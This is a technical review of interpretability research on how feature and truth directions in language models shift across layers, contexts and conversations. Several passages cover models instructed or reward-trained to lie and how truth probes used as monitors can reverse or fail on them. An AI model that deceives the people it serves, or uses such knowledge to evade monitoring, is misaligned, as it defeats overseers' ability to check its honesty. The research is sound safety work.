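| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

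Li and Subramani conclude that circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent but not specific, and that neuron circuits are the reverse. Both findings depend partly on the size of the parts. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and MLPs, so each example's circuit has about 23 parts. With EAP-IG, well over 90% of the circuit parts in the Gemma models are MLPs, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLPs. Circuits that include most of the same 26 MLPs are bound to overlap, and removing nearly all the MLPs would damage performance on any task.

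The low reuse of neurons is also less of a problem than it looks. Each of the five models has at least 229,376 MLP neurons, so the tenth selected for each example is at least about 23,000 neurons, and the 3.9% that recur come to roughly 900. If only about a thousand neurons matter for a task, most of each set is irrelevant to it, and reuse will be low even if the important neurons recur. The recurring neurons clearly matter on most tasks, since removing them reduced accuracy by about 51 points more than removing the same number of other neurons.

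The choice of method is a more serious problem. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP found circuits of heads and MLPs with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

Li and Subramani also tried SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, which were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons. They did not test CLT graphs, but Ameisen and colleagues report a similar problem. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. To work around this, they group latents with related roles by hand. If several narrow latents have the same role on different prompts, the mechanism may be more consistent than the list of latents suggests.

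The test also doesn't account for timing, because its parts aren't labeled by token position. A neuron that acts at the line break in one poem and on the last word in another counts as the same part. Testing whether the rhyme-planning circuit is general would require labeling each part by its place in the couplet and checking whether the same kinds of latents act at the same places in many poems.

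## When the direction of a concept changes

Almost every way of measuring how long a feature lasts relies on a fixed direction. An SAE's encoder tests for the same pattern at every token, the persistence measure of Luo and colleagues projects later activations onto one decoder direction, and most methods for matching layers compare such directions. If the model starts to represent the same concept along a different direction, all these measurements fall, just as they would if the concept had disappeared. This shift in direction is a change in the model, unlike a signal just below a threshold or a missing match at the next layer, which are faults of the dictionary.

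### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and a topic is present with strength 3 in four successive layers. Its direction is (1, 0) at layer 1 and turns by 30° at each later layer. Without the topic, the activation is (0, 0). (The numbers are invented.)

| Layer | Angle | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | (3.0, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
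| 2 | 30° | (2.6, 1.5) | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 60° | (1.5, 2.6) | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 90° | (0, 3.0) | 0 | 3.0 |

At layer 4, the component along the old direction is zero, as it would be without the topic. But the topic is as strong as before, and layer 4 activations with and without it differ by 3. If two latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both have a threshold of 1.0, the first fires in layers 1–3 and the second in layers 2–4, which looks like one feature ending and another beginning.

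Layers only add to the residual stream, so to rotate the activation from (3, 0) to (0, 3) between layers 1 and 4, they have to add (−3, 3). If they added only the new component, (0, 3), the activation would be (3, 3), and its component along the old direction would still be 3.

Once the direction has rotated past 90°, the reading along the old direction is negative. At 180° it is −3, so a latent outputs zero and a probe for truth would label true statements as false. But a reversed reading doesn't prove that the direction has rotated, because the model may instead have come to treat that statement as false. To tell which happened, one can check statements that the text has given no reason to doubt. Their readings should also reverse if the direction has rotated.

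### Reversals within a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues made this comparison in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, appended each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the token "Yes" or "No". A linear probe learned to separate factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Writing $\phi$ for the probe's score, $a^+$ for the factual answer and $a^-$ for the other one, they summarised a set of questions $q_i$ by the margin

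$$\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the order has reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers. The margin on generic science questions turned negative, but the model had also started answering those questions wrongly, so the probe may have measured which answer the model was supposed to give. To reduce this problem, they added opposite-day examples, labelled by the real facts, to the probe's training data and used the new probe for the main experiments.

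They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way (percentage correct):

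| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The factuality direction still separated true from false answers about sound and space. Only the answers about the conversation's topic moved to the opposite side, so the direction did not rotate as a whole. It is better described as representing something like "correct in this conversation", which usually coincides with being true. This is as bad for a monitor as a full rotation would be, because a false claim about chakras gets the score of a true one.

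The evidence that generic facts stay stable is slightly weaker than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled held-out generic questions in the test conversations. This favours layers where those facts hold. However, the order of the conditions was the same at every layer where factuality was readable. The topic sets may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions on consciousness and 9 on chakras.

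The changes seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding a turn in which the assistant criticised its own statements about chakras moved the readings part of the way back. Stories presented as science fiction had much less effect. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27B version, and the 4B version showed little change.

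Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering, using a direction fitted at the token before the answer. Adding this direction made the model more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to say "no" after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, steering on the consciousness questions still worked as expected, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same effect in another. The experiment doesn't show that the directions behind the reversed readings cause the model's answers, because the steering direction comes from a different token.

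They conclude that SAE latents may not keep the same meaning throughout a text either. This is plausible, but they tested directions fitted to labelled examples, not SAE latents.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

A conversation can change whether a model treats a claim as true. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), asked whether context can also change how a model represents ordinary words. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid, a ring or a honeycomb, and linked neighbouring words. The model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, read a long list of words produced by moving at random from neighbour to neighbour or, for the ring, by picking random neighbouring pairs. It had to predict a word that could come next, and could learn which words were neighbours only from the list.

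At each point in the list, they averaged each word's activations over the preceding 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. With enough context, the plot reproduced the grid or the ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. At layer 6 their activations were still close together, as one would expect of two fruits, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the plot too.

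To measure the change without a plot, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues describe the change as sudden, but averaging over 50 tokens limits how precisely we can tell when it happened.

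The old meaning can remain when the new arrangement appears. When the days of the week were used in a scrambled order, the first two components still showed the normal week. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth components, and the model still learned to follow it. A fixed direction for the usual order would have kept working, but it would have missed the order used in the task. Similarly, a direction for fruit may still exist for "apple" and "orange" outside a two-component plot, which shows only the strongest variation.

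Even the ring might arise just from attention copying the previous word. Suppose the words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and attention adds half of the previous word's vector to each token. In a random walk around a ring, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a word's average activation contains a quarter of each neighbour's vector. The dot product of two averages is then 0.5 for neighbours, 0.06 for words two steps apart and zero for words further apart. The first two principal components of these averages form a ring.

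In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying could be the whole explanation. They used walks that mixed two graphs and found that the model represented both at once in perpendicular subspaces. Patching activations in late layers transferred almost all of the model's preference for one graph over the other. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

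A new arrangement may not last or be very useful later. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compares cases where the model must use the arrangement immediately with cases where an instruction comes in between. It also reports that for some combinations of model and graph, the arrangement forms early and then degrades as the context grows.

### Honest and lying prompts across layers

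In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change across layers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction and layer, they defined the factuality direction as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The directions for the honest and lying instructions were roughly parallel in early layers, perpendicular in the middle and nearly opposite by the end.

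If $c_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions at layer $i$, their rotation metric is

$$r = \max_{i \in \text{first half},\; j \in \text{second half}} (c_i - c_j)$$

The score is 0 if the similarity never drops and 2 if the similarity drops from 1 to −1. The table gives the average score over different wordings of the system prompt. The last column compares the result with one from shuffled "true" and "false" (or "left" and "right") labels.

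| Task | Prompt wordings | Rotation metric | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Another person's point of view | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination (control) | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

In the point-of-view task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left. The model has to say which side the plant is on for Alice or for Bob. The direction is the difference between left and right, and its rotation in this task has nothing to do with deception.

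The hallucination control compares questions that the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. Yang and colleagues expected no rotation, because nothing tells the model to change its answer. The metric was lowest for this control, but it was still far from zero and significantly different from the result with shuffled labels. For the task of agreeing with the user, the metric did not differ significantly from the shuffled result. The results therefore don't clearly separate three tasks with rotation from one without. The control also compares different questions, and Yang and colleagues note that no single direction describes the hallucinated answers well.

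"Nearly opposite" also overstates the average result for lying. If the cosine similarity starts at 1, a drop of 1.447 leaves it at about −0.45, which is an angle of 117°. Along the direction halfway between the two, true statements still score higher than false ones on average under both instructions, though the gap is about half as large as along each instruction's own direction.

Such a change can occur without any direction moving. Suppose the model represents whether a statement is true along one fixed direction and the answer it will give along another, perpendicular to the first. Let $p$ and $q$ be the strengths of these two signals. Under the honest instruction, truth and answer agree, so the difference between true and false statements is $(p, q)$. Under the lying instruction the answer reverses, and the difference is $(p, -q)$. The cosine similarity is then

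$$c = \frac{p^2 - q^2}{p^2 + q^2}$$

In early layers, before the model has prepared an answer, $q$ is zero and $c$ is 1. When the answer and truth signals are equally strong, $c$ is 0. When the answer signal is three times as strong as the truth signal, $c$ is −0.8. For the similarity $c$ to be −0.45, the answer signal would need to be about 1.6 times as strong. The point-of-view task has the same structure, since the word "left" becomes "right" when the question is about Bob.

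The results don't fully fit this account on the prompts where the model failed to lie. The model's answers there agreed with the truth, so the metric should have been near zero, but it was 1.03. However, there were only six such prompts, and even the hallucination control scored 0.88.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives direct evidence that a model can still represent the truth when a truth probe's predictions reverse. In this experiment, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

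With the ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on that data could have learned either one. With the rival they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the required answer will look like a reversed truth probe. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may just have found a copy of the input. Still, the information was there, so a reversed reading didn't mean the model had lost it.

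Yang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads behind the change. They replaced heads' outputs in the honest run with their averages from the lying run, and measured how far the answer and the factuality direction moved towards those of the lying run. Most heads had little effect individually, and those with the largest effects were in layers 13 to 15. As they replaced more of the top 30 heads, both effects grew together, while replacing random heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the rotation and the lying have a common cause. The result doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie, and it also fits the two-signal account, because heads that pass on the instruction to lie would change the answer and, through it, the measured direction.

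A crosscoder latent has one direction per layer, and these directions are the same for all prompts. A single latent therefore can't represent a concept whose direction changes across layers in one way when the prompt includes an instruction to be honest and in another way when it doesn't.

### The residual stream as a trajectory

Because averages over many statements don't show what happens on one prompt, Yang and colleagues also followed single prompts from layer to layer along three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying instruction, and successful versus failed lies. The paths for different behaviours began to separate around layer 9, about where the averaged directions started to diverge. A simple classifier given the whole path distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Its accuracy was 77% on new wordings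 of the instruction.

In failed lies, where the model was told to lie but gave the true answer, the paths along the honest–lying direction still resembled those of successful lies. So an activation can contain the instruction even when the model doesn't follow it. Yang and colleagues also gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction, for example by having it play a car salesman. In these cases, a classifier trained on instructed lies was right 68% of the time.

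Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated the whole residual stream as a dynamical system, a point whose position changes step by step. They measured it in Llama 3.1 8B before each attention and MLP block, which gives 64 steps. Individual coordinates changed little from one step to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The distance moved per step, which they call velocity, grew with depth and rose fastest in the last third of the network. The vector's direction still became more stable, which is possible because the vector also gets longer. For example, a sideways step of length 5 turns a vector of length 10 by 27°, but a sideways step of length 8 turns a vector of length 40 by only 11°.

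Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate's value against its slope from step to step. The curves made an average of 10.7 turns over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when the layers were shuffled. They see this as evidence of structured, orbit-like computation, but the number of turns is weak evidence for any special structure. A positive slope means that the value is rising, so any value that goes up and down will circle around such a plot. A random walk with independent steps would make about 11 turns if the slope at each step is calculated from the steps on either side. Shuffling doesn't control for this if it separates the slopes from the steps that follow them.

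In another experiment, they moved the activation for one sentence to arbitrary points in a two-dimensional plane and let the model continue. After a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, the activation tended to return towards its normal path, but after a move at the first or last layer it often ended up far from that path. A model may therefore undo part of an intervention in later layers. But most of these results use only the last token of each text, so they don't show how an activation changes from one token to the next.

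Following only the movement ignores the starting point, which can change what a step means. A change of −4 along a truth direction reverses a reading of 2, taking it to −2, but strengthens a reading of −2, taking it to −6. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) tested how much this matters for recognising correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a probe on a single mid-network activation of Llama-3.1-8B picked the right answer 68.6% of the time. A detector that used only the changes between layers did so 62.2% of the time. Adding two restricted kinds of information about location raised the detector's accuracy to about 74%.

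The paper concludes that motion "under-determines the computation", which is clearly true of a single step but less clearly true of a complete sequence of steps. Together, the steps contain everything in the activation except the token's embedding, so a detector that could add them up would recover nearly everything about the location. The lower score shows that this detector didn't do so, even when the researchers made it four times as wide.

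### Checks for a moved direction

The most direct check is to train a separate probe at every position and layer, and to test each probe at all the others. In the two-dimensional example, probes trained at layers 1 and 2 would each work at the other layer, but probes trained at layers 1 and 4 would not. If the direction rotates slowly, a probe's accuracy will fall gradually with distance from where it was trained. If the model switches abruptly from one direction to another, the layers will form two groups, and probes will transfer well only within their own group.

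| Old probe at the new place | New probe at the new place | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old direction still carries the information |
| At chance | Works | The direction moved, or the new probe uses a different clue |
| Reversed | Works | The direction reversed, or the old probe measured something that is now opposite to the concept |
| At chance | At chance | The information is gone, or no linear probe can read it |

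In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) give a realistic example. They trained probes to recognise single questions that lack the information needed for an answer, then applied them to 423 conversations in which the user revealed the details of a task one turn at a time. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, these probes had AUCs of only 0.20 to 0.55. New probes trained on the conversations reached AUCs of 0.925 to 0.935, and their directions were 57–81° away from the space of the original probes' directions.

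This result may not show that the direction has moved, because a classifier given only the words of the user's turns did just as well as the new probes. The new probes may have picked up on wording that reveals how much the user has said, in which case the old and new directions represent different things. A new probe is better evidence of a moved direction if it clearly outperforms a classifier given only the words.

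The angle between two directions also depends on how the activations are scaled. Kamiński and colleagues compared different kinds of unanswerable questions and found that questions nobody can answer seemed to have a direction of their own in all six models. This separation disappeared in every model when they rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction. Yang and colleagues' cosines might also change with this rescaling. Transfer depends on the choice of layer too. Between mathematics and reading-comprehension questions, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at one set of layers. Adding two more datasets changed which layer counted as best in three of the models, and the range became 0.38 to 0.94.

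Training a new probe can make it look as if a concept's direction has changed when the old direction still works. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new truth probe for each, using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the new probes' AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a probe trained on another prompt and kept fixed stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on conversations with the ally.

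Fixed probes can also fail. When the model had to infer the secret bit by comparing two quantities, a probe from the original task fell to 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting fixed and new probes side by side. The training data should also include cases that separate the concept from its likely substitutes, such as a true statement the model has to deny.

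Steering can test causally whether a concept has moved. If it has, adding its new direction at the new place should have the effect that the old direction had at the old place, and adding the old direction at the new place should do little. A failure to steer is harder to interpret, because the direction that best reveals a piece of information may not be the one that most affects the model's behaviour. In one of Jayabahu's models, steering with the direction that read the truth perfectly moved the share of truthful answers to the rival (on trials where the bit was 1) only between 37% and 52%. Steering with the direction trained on the ally alone, which read the truth in reverse, moved it between 16% and 93%.

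These checks need labels, which most SAE latents don't have, but the latent's own firing can serve as the label. For example, one could train a probe on layer 4 activations to predict whether a topic latent fired on the same token at layer 1, or train it on later tokens to predict whether the latent fired 16 tokens earlier. If the probe succeeds where the readout along the latent's own direction is zero, the later activation still contains some information about what made the latent fire. That information may be only the identity of the word, so here too the probe has to do better than a classifier given only the words.
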